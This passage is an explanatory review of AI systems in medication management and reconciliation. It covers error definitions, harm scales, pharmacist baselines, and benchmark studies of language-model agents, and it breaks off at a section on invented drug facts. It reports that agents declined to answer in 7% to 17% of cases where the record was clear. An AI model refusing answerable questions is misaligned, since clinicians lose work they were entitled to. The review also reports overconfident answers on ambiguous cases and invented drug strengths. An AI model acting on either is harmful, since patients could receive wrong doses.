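# Safety of AI agents in medication management and reconciliation

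## How medicines are managed and where errors arise

Medication management means choosing medicines for a patient, supplying them, making sure the patient takes them correctly and monitoring their effects. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, patients and relatives all take part, and computers have helped with some of the work for decades. AI systems built on language models, which are trained on text to read and write language, now compile medication lists, prepare pharmacy labels, advise patients at home, and check, suggest and renew prescriptions. Most of these tasks are routine, but an error in any of them can injure someone. The severity of the harm depends on the medicine, the step where the error happens and whether anyone catches it.

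### One patient, seven steps

For example, a 76-year-old woman might go home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. She takes eight medicines: apixaban to prevent blood clots; insulin for diabetes; methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, with folic acid to limit its side effects; ramipril and bisoprolol for her blood pressure and heart; atorvastatin for cholesterol; and paracetamol for pain. The hospital doctors paused the methotrexate during the infection and lowered her insulin dose because she was eating little. She also takes ibuprofen that she buys at the supermarket, but it isn't in any of her records.

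Her care starts from a history of what she takes. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist compiles it on admission from her own account, her family doctor's record and the boxes in her bag. When she leaves, someone has to compare it with the hospital's orders and settle the differences, which is called medication reconciliation. The ibuprofen is easy to miss, and with apixaban it raises her risk of bleeding. Anti-inflammatory painkillers of this type, anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs account for over a third of hospital admissions from avoidable drug harm, according to Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, a study of medication error in England. A gap in the history can also cause harm the same day. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, describe a man with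 learning difficulties who was given insulin by a visiting health worker 30 minutes after an earlier dose that he had not mentioned, and who spent the night in hospital.

Next, the hospital doctor writes the discharge prescription, and the family doctor then takes over prescribing. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models against pharmacists, sorts prescription errors into 14 types. These include obvious errors, such as a wrong dose or a drug to which the patient is allergic, and less obvious ones, such as paracetamol alongside a cold remedy that already contains it, tablets for someone who cannot swallow, or the instruction "as directed". For this woman, the doctor may restart methotrexate too soon or fail to make anyone responsible for restarting it.

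A pharmacist then checks the prescription for doses out of range, interactions and duplicates, and rings the prescriber if something looks wrong. The check depends on the information available to the pharmacist. In one of Cooper and colleagues' cases, a receptionist issued a prescription for one tablet twice a day instead of once, and the pharmacist, who had served the patient before, noticed the error and corrected it. A pharmacist meeting that patient for the first time would have had much less information with which to spot it.

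When dispensing a medicine, pharmacy staff pick the product, measure the quantity and print the label. The same collection of cases includes a dispensing error that harmed a child with epilepsy. The manufacturer supplied the phenobarbital at 25 mg per millilitre, but the pharmacy's label gave the strength as 25 mg per five millilitres. The child received five times the prescribed dose and ended up on a ventilator in intensive care.

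In hospital, nurses usually give each dose. At home, patients or their carers do this, according to *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a primer from AHRQ, the US federal agency for health-care quality. The woman may go back to her old insulin dose because the old instructions are still on the fridge, or take the methotrexate every day because she takes all her other medicines every day.

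Monitoring means blood counts and liver tests for methotrexate, kidney function for ramipril and apixaban, and glucose readings for insulin. The family doctor's practice orders most of the tests, and somebody there has to read the results and act on them. If a test isn't ordered or nobody acts on the result, the mistake can go unnoticed for months.

The last step is renewal, when the practice reissues her regular medicines, often without seeing her. According to Elliott and colleagues, repeat items make up 77% of everything that English pharmacies dispense in the community. If nobody has copied the hospital's changes into the practice record, the renewal restores the old insulin dose. Everyone after that point can do their job properly, with the right product and a correct label, and she still gets the wrong treatment. Mistakes in the medication list are hard to catch because later checks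 tend to compare each step with that list.

### Errors, near misses and harm

A medication error is a preventable failure in prescribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a medicine, even if it causes no harm. An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from a medicine, whether or not an error caused it. For example, an allergic reaction in someone with no known allergy is an adverse drug event without an error. In an example from AHRQ, a prescription for the wrong dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, is an error even if the pharmacist stops it.

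The standard American definition, in NCC MERP's *About Medication Errors*, is broad: it covers any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use or harm, including while the medicine is in the patient's own hands. (The initials stand for the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention.)

A near miss is an event that did not reach the patient. *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), gives the example of a nurse who discovers a dispensing error just before giving the drug. If the nurse hands over the wrong tablet and the patient refuses it, IHI no longer classes the event as a near miss. IHI treats "potential adverse event" as another name for a near miss, while AHRQ uses "potential ADE" for a wrong dose that the patient did receive, without consequences. Near-miss counts from different hospitals may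 therefore not be comparable. Under either usage, a wrong dose that an AI system proposes and a pharmacist catches is still an error.

Researchers mostly grade the consequences of an error on one of two scales. The NCC MERP (2022) index has nine categories. The examples below are all based on one invented error, in which the woman's weekly methotrexate is labelled as daily.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
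|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | The label software offers "daily" as its default |
| B | An error occurs but does not reach the patient | The pharmacist spots the label and corrects it |
| C | The error reaches the patient without harm | She takes one extra dose and feels nothing |
| D | Staff must monitor the patient to confirm that there is no harm, or step in to prevent it | She has blood tests, which are normal |
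| E | Temporary harm that needs intervention | She needs treatment for mouth ulcers |
| F | Temporary harm with a hospital admission or a longer stay | Her blood count falls and she goes into hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | Her kidneys do not recover |
| H | The patient needs intervention to sustain life | She develops sepsis and needs a ventilator |
| I | The error may have contributed to death | She dies of the infection |

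One detail matters for software that drops an item from a list: NCC MERP counts an error of omission as having reached the patient.

The World Health Organization (WHO) scale grades harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. Mild harm needs minimal treatment at most. Moderate harm includes permanent or long-term harm, as well as extra treatment and longer hospital stays. Severe harm involves a life-saving or other major intervention, a shortened life or major lasting damage. Cooper and colleagues found 21 schemes for grading harm in research on primary care, meaning general practice and other care outside hospital. Among the schemes designed for that setting, four treated a hospital admission as severe harm and two as moderate. Cooper and colleagues also criticised the WHO scale for leaving out psychological harm, and built their own version that includes it, along with near misses and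 cases where the report has too little detail to judge.

Both scales describe what happened to a real patient, whereas the grade in AI research is often a forecast. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a clinician estimated what would happen if someone followed the system's faulty advice without checking it. This is a reasonable way to study a system before it affects patients, but it produces a clinical opinion about harm rather than a count of injuries.

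Some medicines leave much less room for error than others. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) list *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines high-alert medicines as those with a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. Errors with these medicines are not necessarily more common. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, and some insulin is five times as concentrated as the usual kind. Too much of an anticoagulant causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. Methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly, and taking it daily can kill. ISMP suggests extra safeguards for such drugs, including standard ordering, limited access, automated alerts and redundant checks. An error rate averaged over all medicines is a poor measure of an AI system's safety unless errors with these drugs are reported separately.

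### How much harm, and why the estimates disagree

Most figures for medication errors in England are based on work by Elliott and colleagues, who multiplied error rates from UK studies by the number of items and doses in a year and estimated 237 million errors annually. Giving doses in hospitals and care homes accounts for 54% of the total, prescribing for 21%, dispensing for 16%, monitoring for 7% and discharge from hospital for 1.4%. The discharge share is small because each discharge counts only once. Discharge has the highest error rate, with errors in 20.8% of prescriptions, though that figure comes from mental health hospitals.

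The total number of errors is a poor guide to danger, because about 72% of them had little or no potential for harm. Primary care produced 38% of all errors but 71% of the 66 million that could cause moderate or severe harm. Monitoring accounted for only 7% of errors but, according to the study's table, more than half of the 4.8 million potentially severe ones. That result depends heavily on one study of general practices, whose reviewers rated 16% of monitoring errors as potentially severe. The total is also sensitive to assumptions about error rates and doses per day. Other plausible assumptions raised it to as much as 590 million, while the number of potentially harmful errors rose only to 93 million.

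Elliott and colleagues had to use different data to estimate costs and deaths, because almost no British research follows medication errors through to patient harm. Their lowest estimate is £98.5 million and 1,708 deaths a year, counting only harm that reviewers judged definitely avoidable. Including possibly avoidable harm raises the figures to £728 million and 14,013 deaths. Assuming longer hospital stays and counting a wider range of services raises them to £1.6 billion and 22,303 deaths. The highest estimate of deaths is thirteen times the lowest, mostly because it includes possibly avoidable harm. The lowest estimate is also uncertain, because 1,081 of its 1,708 deaths come from scaling up 14 deaths in a study of 3,695 hospital episodes.

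The best-known global estimate is less well supported. WHO's *Medication Without Harm* puts the worldwide cost of medication errors at $42 billion a year, which WHO described when it launched the campaign in 2017 as almost 1% of global health spending. In a comment on the campaign, Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2022), coordinator of the health-information network HIFA, traced the figure to Aitken and Gorokhovich (2012), in *Advancing the Responsible Use of Medicines*. That report estimated $500 billion in avoidable costs from six kinds of poor medicine use, including medication error. Pakenham-Walsh said its error data covered only hospitals and dated from 2006 to 2011. OECD's *The economics of medication safety* later estimated more than $54 billion for the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries alone, counting avoidable admissions and longer stays. The cost in those countries cannot exceed the worldwide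 total, so the two figures must measure different things.

American figures conflict in the same way. WHO estimates at least one death a day and about 1.3 million people injured a year. Yang and colleagues cite 7,000 to 9,000 deaths and over $40 billion a year, which would be nearly all of the $42 billion WHO estimates for the whole world.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which errors they count and how thoroughly they look for them. The National Academies in the United States observed that published error rates depend on the detection method. Pharmacists who review prescriptions, for example, will mostly find prescription errors. *Medication Errors in Primary Healthcare*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one such project in which these made up 87% of the errors, compared with 21% in the English estimate by Elliott and colleagues. The same review cites research in which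 patients' own mistakes were about a quarter of the total. Elliott and colleagues exclude those mistakes, so their 237 million errors would not include the woman's daily methotrexate if the mistake were hers. A promise that an AI system will prevent some percentage of medication errors therefore means little unless it specifies which errors were counted and who counted them.

The firmest global estimate is probably of patient harm rather than cost. A WHO review found that around one patient in 20 suffers preventable harm from medicines. Citing that review, Normand and colleagues report that more than a quarter of these events are severe or life-threatening. In developing countries, 7% of patients suffer such harm, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Issues New Guidance for Reducing Avoidable Harm from Medicines*.

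### Four kinds of system

Fixed-rule software follows rules that people wrote in advance, such as showing a warning whenever a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to someone on methotrexate. The same input always gives the same output. Normand and colleagues used ten such rules to search the records of 200,000 patients in north-west England, and 8,326 patients met at least one. But this software cannot find hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, and rules that ignore context produce so many warnings that clinicians start to dismiss them (alert fatigue).

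Statistical models learn patterns from past records and return a score, such as the probability that a dose is a mistake given what similar patients received. They can flag an unusual order even if no one has written a rule for it. The score is unreliable when past prescribing was poor or the patient is unlike those in the training data.

Advisory language models can read a whole record and answer in prose. In the main experiment by Normand and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went through each patient's coded history in date order and returned the problems it had found, the evidence and a proposed action. It could not look anything up or make any changes. When the model was run ten times on the same patient record, its assessments differed meaningfully for most patients, which does not happen with fixed rules.

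Agents are language-model systems that use tools to do things such as query a record, look up a dose, message a pharmacy or send a prescription. One of these tools may well be a fixed-rule interaction checker. Tools can make a system safer, since Normand and colleagues think that being able to request more information would help with the overconfident advice they saw. But tools can also remove the need for a clinician's approval. Bad advice has no effect until a clinician accepts it, whereas an agent authorized to send prescriptions can act on its own mistake unless someone has built in a check.

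Three measures recur in tests of all these systems. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a problem whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without a problem whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have a problem, and it determines whether a busy pharmacist will keep reading the flags. The advising model in the NHS study had a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 83.1% and a positive predictive value of 94.5%, but the clinician grading it could see its answers, which probably raised the agreement between them.

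Positive predictive value also depends on how common problems are among the patients tested. Nearly three-quarters of the patients in that study had a problem, because the researchers deliberately chose many risky cases. Most ordinary patients don't have one, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags among them even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. All three measures cover only whether a system can tell if something is wrong, so a system can score well on them and still name the wrong drug or propose an unsafe remedy.

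## Building and reconciling the medication list

A hospital, a family doctor and a pharmacy each keep their own list of a patient's medicines, and the medicines in the patient's home are in effect another list. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a scoping review of research on automating reconciliation, describes three core tasks: creating the best possible medication history, identifying discrepancies and resolving them. Someone then has to give the agreed list to whoever next takes over the patient's care, or the work is lost.

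### From several lists to one

The first step is to gather sources, each of which has different limitations. The patient or a carer knows what the patient actually takes, but may forget a name or not think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine. Pharmacy records show the product and date of each supply, but not whether anyone took it. The family doctor's record lists what the practice prescribes, including old items that nobody has removed. A discharge letter should contain the hospital's changes, but the doctor who wrote it may have forgotten some.

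A pharmacist, doctor or nurse uses these sources to build the best possible medication history, which lists the name, dose, route and frequency of each medicine. The history draws on at least two sources, one of which is usually the patient or carer. Where the sources conflict, the person compiling the history has to judge which to believe, before anyone compares the history with an order.

The next step is to match the entries that refer to the same medicine. Any difference that remains is a discrepancy, and someone has to find out whether a clinician intended it. If nobody recorded the reason for an intended change, the next doctor may mistake it for an error and reverse it. Resolving a discrepancy means changing the order or recording why it should stand, often after calling the prescriber. The final list then goes to the patient, the family doctor and the pharmacy, with the reason for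 each change.

### A worked example

Suppose the 76-year-old woman has been home from hospital for three days. A pharmacist at her family doctor's practice has the practice record, the discharge letter and her pharmacy's supply history, and phones her. The practice record also lists a ninth medicine, amlodipine, for blood pressure. Five items need attention.

| Medicine | What the lists contain | What a program can detect | What a person has to find out |
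|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | "Apixaban 5 mg twice a day" on the practice record, "Eliquis 5 mg twice a day" in the letter | Eliquis is a brand of apixaban | Whether she has a box of each and takes both |
| Insulin | 20 units a day on the practice record, 14 in the letter | The doses differ | Whether the lower dose is still right now that she is eating again |
| Amlodipine | On the practice record, but the pharmacy last supplied it eleven months ago | There is no recent supply | Whether a doctor stopped it or she did, and why |
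| Ibuprofen | On none of the lists | Nothing | That she takes it, how much and how often |
| Methotrexate | On the practice record, missing from the letter | An entry is missing | Whether the hospital paused it, stopped it or forgot it |

Apixaban listed once by that name and once as Eliquis, its brand name, is the easiest case for software, which can look up both names in a drug dictionary. A program that only compares text would treat them as two medicines and might put both on the merged list, doubling the dose of an anticoagulant.

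The hospital changed her insulin deliberately, but the reason for the change no longer applies. Always following the newest document would leave her on too little insulin, and favouring the practice record would undo the hospital's change without anyone asking about her blood sugar. She tells the pharmacist that her doctor stopped the amlodipine last year because her ankles swelled. From the supply gap alone, a program could not have determined whether her doctor had stopped the drug or she had stopped taking it without telling anyone.

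The ibuprofen isn't in any of the records, so the pharmacist learns about it by asking the woman, as a conversational agent could, and adds it to the list. Whether the woman should take it with apixaban is a question for medication review. The pharmacist has to ring the ward to find out whether the methotrexate was omitted deliberately. The woman may restart the drug too early if the pharmacist assumes the omission was a mistake, or her arthritis may go untreated for months if the pharmacist assumes it was deliberate.

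A program with access to all three records could therefore detect four of the five problems, but it could settle only whether Eliquis and apixaban are the same drug.

### How often lists are wrong

About half of hospital patients have at least one unintended medication discrepancy. In the best-known study, as summarised in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), Cornish and colleagues (2005) found one in more than half of patients admitted on four or more regular medicines, and nearly 40% of the discrepancies could have caused moderate to severe harm. *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies* also found unintended discrepancies in half of the older patients it studied in Jordan. *Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge* cites research that found discrepancies to be about as common at discharge as at admission,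 and that those at admission led to an adverse drug event in a fifth of cases, even during a short stay.

The number of unintended discrepancies per patient varies more. *Study of Medication Reconciliation Process at the Time of Admission* found 0.55 in one teaching hospital, against 1.5 to 2.3 in several earlier studies, and suggested that electronic records and staff training might explain the low figure. The count also depends on how thoroughly staff check. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, physicians recorded 189 medicines for 65 newly admitted patients, while pharmacists who took their own histories from the same patients found 334.

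Omission is the most common type of discrepancy in nearly all of these studies. Among those 65 patients, 28% of discrepancies were intended but undocumented, as were 37% in the Jordanian study. If a program reported every difference as an error, roughly a third of its reports would be wrong in hospitals like these, and a doctor who acted on the wrong ones would reverse decisions that a colleague had made for good reasons.

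### What pharmacists achieve

Pharmacist-led reconciliation is the human baseline for an AI system, and it reduces discrepancies more reliably than harm. In *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, patients whose medicines a pharmacist had reconciled went home with an average of 1.9 discrepancies, compared with 2.6 for the others, but their use of health care did not fall significantly. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

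The first MARQUIS study, a quality-improvement project in American hospitals, also reduced unintended discrepancies. *Design of MARQUIS2*, which describes the follow-up project, reports that five hospitals achieved this with a toolkit of good practices. Software is one part of the revised toolkit, which also covers training in history-taking, clear roles for each profession, better access to sources, extra attention to high-risk patients and counselling at discharge.

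Evidence on injuries is thinner. *Impact of pharmacist-supported transition of care services*, a systematic review of studies from the Middle East and North Africa, pooled two randomised trials with 801 patients and found 66% lower odds of a preventable adverse drug event within 30 days of discharge. But the confidence interval for that reduction ran from 6% to 87%, the trials' results differed considerably, and the patients who reported the events knew which group they were in. Two other reviews cited in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* reached opposite conclusions on whether pharmacists reduce hospital use. A Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence for reconciliation as very low.

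One likely reason is that hospitals often do reconciliation badly, because it takes a lot of time and staff under pressure skip parts of it. The best argument for automation is that software could do the tedious comparison for every patient. But even if an AI system matched pharmacists at finding discrepancies, we would still need evidence that it reduces harm to patients.

### What researchers have automated

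Most research has dealt with compiling the medication history. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* covers 94 studies published up to June 2024 and excludes tools based only on fixed rules. All 94 worked on some part of the medication history. Of these, 92 extracted information about medicines from text or images, and the other two looked for likely omissions in pharmacy lists. Only two studies went on to identify discrepancies, and none tried to resolve them.

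Most extraction studies did not capture all the information that reconciliation needs. Of the 72 studies that used free text, 57 picked out details such as doses and frequencies, but only 28 linked each detail to the right medicine. Only nine looked for changes, such as a stopped drug or a new dose, which are the best clues to intent. Another 21 studies used images, mostly of pills, and none of the pill studies reported using photographs taken by patients.

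One of the two studies that identified discrepancies extracted medicines from clinical notes, compared them with the discharge prescriptions, and labelled each as matched or discrepant. In the other, patients confirmed the entries on a list taken from their health record and added any missing medicines, and the software marked the differences. The second design could have caught the woman's ibuprofen.

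Ninety-three of the 94 studies only developed models using past data, and the other was a usability study. An early usability trial, *An observational study to evaluate the usability and intent to adopt* (Long, Yuan and Poonawala, 2016), included only 10 patients, who used a tablet program that guided them through their medicines.

The review probably understates what is possible now, because its search ended before most work with large language models and could not cover commercial products that researchers had not evaluated. But better models alone will not remove the reason it gives for the absence of the third task, resolving discrepancies. To learn this task, a model needs examples labelled with what the clinician intended, and real records seldom contain that information.

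Commercial designs have the same limit. Corti's *Reconcile every medication list*, a product page for an AI agent, describes software that matches brand and generic names, compares medication lists line by line, and sorts each medicine into Continue, Start, Stop, Change or Needs Clarification. The clinician settles each conflict with the patient, and the agent does not choose the correct list.

*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes a voice agent called AMREC. A fine-tuned version of the small language model Llama-3.1-8B first extracts 18 elements from each prescription. The agent then goes through the list aloud with the patient, corrects whatever the patient disputes, and asks about any other medicines.

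The extraction step was 98.3% accurate across the 18 elements in each prescription. That works out at about three errors in every ten prescriptions, or between two and three for a patient with eight medicines. The danger depends on which elements were wrong, since an error in the dose matters far more than one in the wording.

In user tests, AMREC could confirm, correct, remove and add medicines. The abstract gives no error rate for these conversations, and the 98.3% figure does not measure how often the agent mishears a drug name or accepts a patient's mistaken correction. AMREC's developers say it needs more work before deployment.

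### Copying a list from a digital record

A language model has to read the record without losing items before it can compare anything. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested how the layout of the data affects this. The records followed FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging data between health systems. FHIR stores each prescription as a separate block with labelled fields for the drug's name and code, the date and a status such as "active" or "completed". In Pator's data, every refill created a new block, so a patient with a long-standing illness could have hundreds of blocks for a handful of drugs.

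Pator used 200 synthetic patients, each with between one and 16 active medicines, and presented their prescriptions in four formats:

- Raw JSON, the nested code in which FHIR data usually travels
- A table with one row per prescription
- A narrative with one sentence per medicine, the active ones first under their own heading
- A timeline in date order, with active and past medicines mixed together

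Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had to list the active medicines, for a total of 4,000 runs. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed medicines that are active) and recall (the share of active medicines that the model listed). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect list scores 1 and a high score requires both high precision and high recall. The number in each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

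| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

Changing from raw JSON to the narrative raised Mistral-7B's score by 19 points without retraining. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, and the difference for Phi-3.5-mini was not statistically significant. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the narrative already listed active medicines separately from old ones. BioMistral-7B, which had extra training on medical papers, mostly produced garbled text or repeated its instructions.

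Pator recommends the narrative for models up to 8B and raw JSON at 70B, but very little evidence supports the 70B recommendation. With the narrative, Llama-3.3-70B produced perfect lists for 197 patients and lost points only on three answers that the scoring software could not parse. The low timeline score is also partly an artefact, because the software required an exact match. The model sometimes added a code number to a correct drug name, which counted as both an invention and an omission.

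The models omitted drugs more often than they invented them. Excluding BioMistral-7B, precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and format, and equal in the other. The models were more likely to omit drugs with long names. With raw JSON, Mistral-7B omitted hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood-pressure drug, for 34 of the 53 patients who were taking it.

The number of active medicines mattered much more than the length of the record. Mistral-7B found 96% of the medicines when a patient had one and 24% when a patient had eleven. The smaller models began to fail at around seven to ten medicines, a range that would include the woman with nine entries. Llama-3.3-70B stayed almost perfect up to 16 medicines, so this weakness seems to disappear in larger models.

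Pator suggests that clinicians treat such a list as confirmed but incomplete and concentrate on finding what is missing. This is harder than catching an invented drug, which a reviewer can do by checking the listed drug against the record. To find an omission, she has to go back through the sources, which is most of the work the software was meant to save.

The test also leaves out most of reconciliation, because it used only one list and the right answer was whatever the record marked as active. A one-line program that selects those entries would have scored 100%. The study is a useful test of whether models drop items when they copy. Pator expects lower scores on real records, which contain typing errors and gaps.

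### Records that are incomplete or out of date

In real records, "active" often means only that nobody has marked the drug as stopped. The woman's amlodipine was listed as active for a year for this reason, and a model that copied the practice record perfectly would have repeated the mistake.

The information needed to correct the medication list may be elsewhere in the same record. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) compared doctors' notes with the coded medication history in electronic health records. The notes often recorded that a doctor had started, stopped, paused or changed a medicine when the coded history for the same visit did not. A researcher who treats the coded history as the truth will therefore mark a model wrong when it finds a real change that appears only in the notes.

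Sometimes the missing information is in another organisation's system. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* notes that clinicians often cannot see records from outside their own organisation, and this limits an AI system just as much. Even imported data may be incomplete. Prescription instructions used to arrive at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta as free text, often with parts missing, according to Healthcare IT News' *AI improves medication management and aids caregivers at Emory Healthcare*. Emory now uses an AI engine that standardises the wording and interprets missing details. This saves typing, but a frequency the software inferred, such as "daily" for methotrexate, can look exactly like one a doctor wrote. A system should therefore mark whatever it has filled in.

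The age of a record entry is one clue to its reliability. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks a patient's statements in conversation against her FHIR record. Its language model gives less weight to a two-year-old medication list but still treats an old allergy entry as reliable, since allergies tend to persist. When the patient mentions a medicine that is not in the record, the system reports a gap and assesses whether it poses an immediate risk. The approach is sensible as long as age only lowers confidence in a list, since some patients take the same tablets for a decade and their old lists are still correct.

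### Tests on real hospital records

Two studies from 2026 tested agents on real patients' records from MIMIC-IV, an anonymised database covering 2008 to 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their results may not carry over to hospitals that keep records differently.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that handles simulated emergency visits from the first question to admission. Its tasks included finding out which medicines patients took at home and entering them in the record. MIRA listed 95.2% of the medicines in the hospital's own reconciliation record, and 99.6% of those it listed were correct, so omissions again far outnumbered invented entries.

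Those figures count only drug names. A physician separately checked 468 prescriptions for 56 patients, covering both home medicines and new orders, and judged the numerical dose correct in 97.6% and the route correct in 97%. The patient in each conversation was another language model, which answered from the real patient's notes. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been more orderly than people in an emergency department, who contradict themselves and forget things. Because the hospital's list was the standard, MIRA would not be marked down for missing a patient's ibuprofen if the hospital had never learned about it either. *Rationale and design of the Multicenter Medication Reconciliation Quality Improvement Study (MARQUIS)* describes the stricter standard used at the MARQUIS hospitals, a fresh medication history taken by a trained pharmacist.

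The other study came closer to the question of intent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, gave 16 AI systems 25 kinds of question about hospital records, with 30 cases of each. In the reconciliation cases, an agent had to compare the patient's home medicines on arrival, the drugs given in hospital and the discharge list, and decide whether there was a clinically significant discrepancy. It could answer in one of four ways:

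- Yes, if at least one serious difference had no documented reason, such as a home medicine that the hospital paused and never restarted
- No, if every difference was trivial or a documented, intended change
- Not enough data, if one of the lists was missing
- Medically ambiguous, if the record could not establish whether a difference was intended, in which case a human should look at it

On average, the systems were right in 66% of these cases. Claude Opus 5 did best with 87%, and the two weakest, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 53%. GPT-5.5, which had the highest score across all 25 kinds of question, reached only 60% on this one. With 30 cases, each answer changes a score by more than three percentage points, so small gaps between systems mean little, but the best system got ten more cases right than the weakest two.

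The answer key is uncertain. A panel of three AI models produced most of it by majority vote, and clinicians checked a sample. When the panel had reached a majority, the clinicians agreed with it in 91% of cases. Two clinicians judging the same case agreed only 80% of the time, so some of the systems' errors may be matters of opinion. The test also required only one verdict per admission, so an agent could be marked correct for answering "yes" even if it missed a second discrepancy.

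When the record could not settle a question, the 16 systems tested by Chatrath and colleagues still gave a definite yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. They declined to answer when the record was clear in 7% to 17% of cases, and for every system this rate was lower than the first. Both rates cover all 25 kinds of question together, but the first error bears directly on reconciliation. With the woman's methotrexate, a system that answers when it should defer might report an accidental omission or a deliberate stop just as confidently, and the pharmacist would have no reason to ring the ward.

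## Choosing, dosing and checking a prescription

Suppose the ward staff confirm that they only paused the woman's methotrexate, and the infection has now cleared. Her family doctor has to write a new prescription, but the corrected medication list contains only part of the information needed. The dose has to suit her current kidney function, and the instructions have to be clear enough that nobody reads "weekly" as "daily".

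### What a safe order needs

A complete order might read: methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets, six tablets (15 mg) by mouth once a week on Mondays, for rheumatoid arthritis.

The indication is included because one drug can be used for quite different treatments. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of prescribing by language models, uses the example of methotrexate, which treats rheumatoid arthritis at low oral doses and is given as chemotherapy at high intravenous doses. A pharmacist who knows that the prescription is for rheumatoid arthritis can tell that a daily dose must be a mistake.

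The right dose depends on the patient's kidney function and weight. The kidneys remove methotrexate, so a dose that was safe before a patient had pneumonia may be too high if her kidney function has fallen since. Weight determines most children's doses and some adult ones, including treatment doses of enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant. Poor kidney function can also rule out a drug entirely. Chen and colleagues note that heparin and enoxaparin share a therapeutic code, although only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment.

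Route, form and frequency have to fit both the product and the patient. The error list that Yang and colleagues compiled for their pharmacist comparison also includes preparation and timing errors, such as diluting an injection with the wrong fluid or giving an antibiotic too early or too late before surgery.

The prescriber then has to check the new drug against everything else the woman takes. Her ibuprofen can slow the removal of methotrexate from her body, and taking methotrexate with trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, can damage the bone marrow. Allergies extend to related drugs, so a penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin even if the allergy field doesn't list it.

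Some of these checks depend on facts about medicines, which a database can hold. Others depend on facts about the patient that may be missing from the record, such as a recent weight or kidney test.

### A tenfold dose error

Potassium replacement has a simple dosing rule, so it is a good example of how a dose can go wrong. In one *MedAgentBench* task (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to order 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L that the patient's blood level is below 3.5 mEq/L. (One milliequivalent, or mEq, of potassium equals one millimole.) Suppose a woman who has had diarrhoea has a level of 3.2 mEq/L, and the pharmacy stocks a 10% solution of potassium chloride.

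1. Shortfall: 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 mEq/L
2. Dose: 0.3 ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 30 mEq
3. Weight of potassium chloride, at about 74.6 mg per mEq: 30 × 74.6 ≈ 2,240 mg
4. Strength of the solution: 10% means 10 g in 100 mL, which is 100 mg/mL
5. Volume: 2,240 ÷ 100 = 22.4 mL

Suppose that step 4 wrongly converts "10%" to 10 mg/mL. The volume becomes 224 mL, which contains 300 mEq, enough to cause a fatal heart rhythm. The arithmetic is correct, but one unit is wrong. The pharmacy label that led to a child receiving five times the prescribed phenobarbital contained the same kind of error.

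The work divides naturally between several tools and a person:

| Task | Best suited to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest potassium result and any notes about diarrhoea or trouble swallowing | Language model | The information is scattered, and some of it is in prose |
| Check for interactions, such as ramipril, which raises potassium | Drug database | These are known facts, and the check should run every time |
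| Look up the strength of the solution and the maximum single dose | Drug database | A plausible guess is dangerous |
| Convert the units and multiply | Calculator | The same input always gives the same answer |
| Decide whether to treat, and when to repeat the blood test | Prescriber | The decision depends on her kidneys, her symptoms and her other medicines |

A calculator doesn't protect against a wrong input. If the model passes it the wrong strength, 10 mg/mL, it will return 224 mL every time. The strength should go straight from the database to the calculator, with its unit attached, and a separate limit should block any single dose above the hospital's maximum. Developers have begun to divide the work this way. The second version of MedAgentBench added built-in tools for calculation, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models.

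### Invented drug facts

Looking up a drug's strength matters because language models sometimes invent one. Such a fabrication, a false statement presented as fact, can be hard to spot because it has the same form as a true one. *Large language models management of medications* describes three tests that Henry, Xu and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

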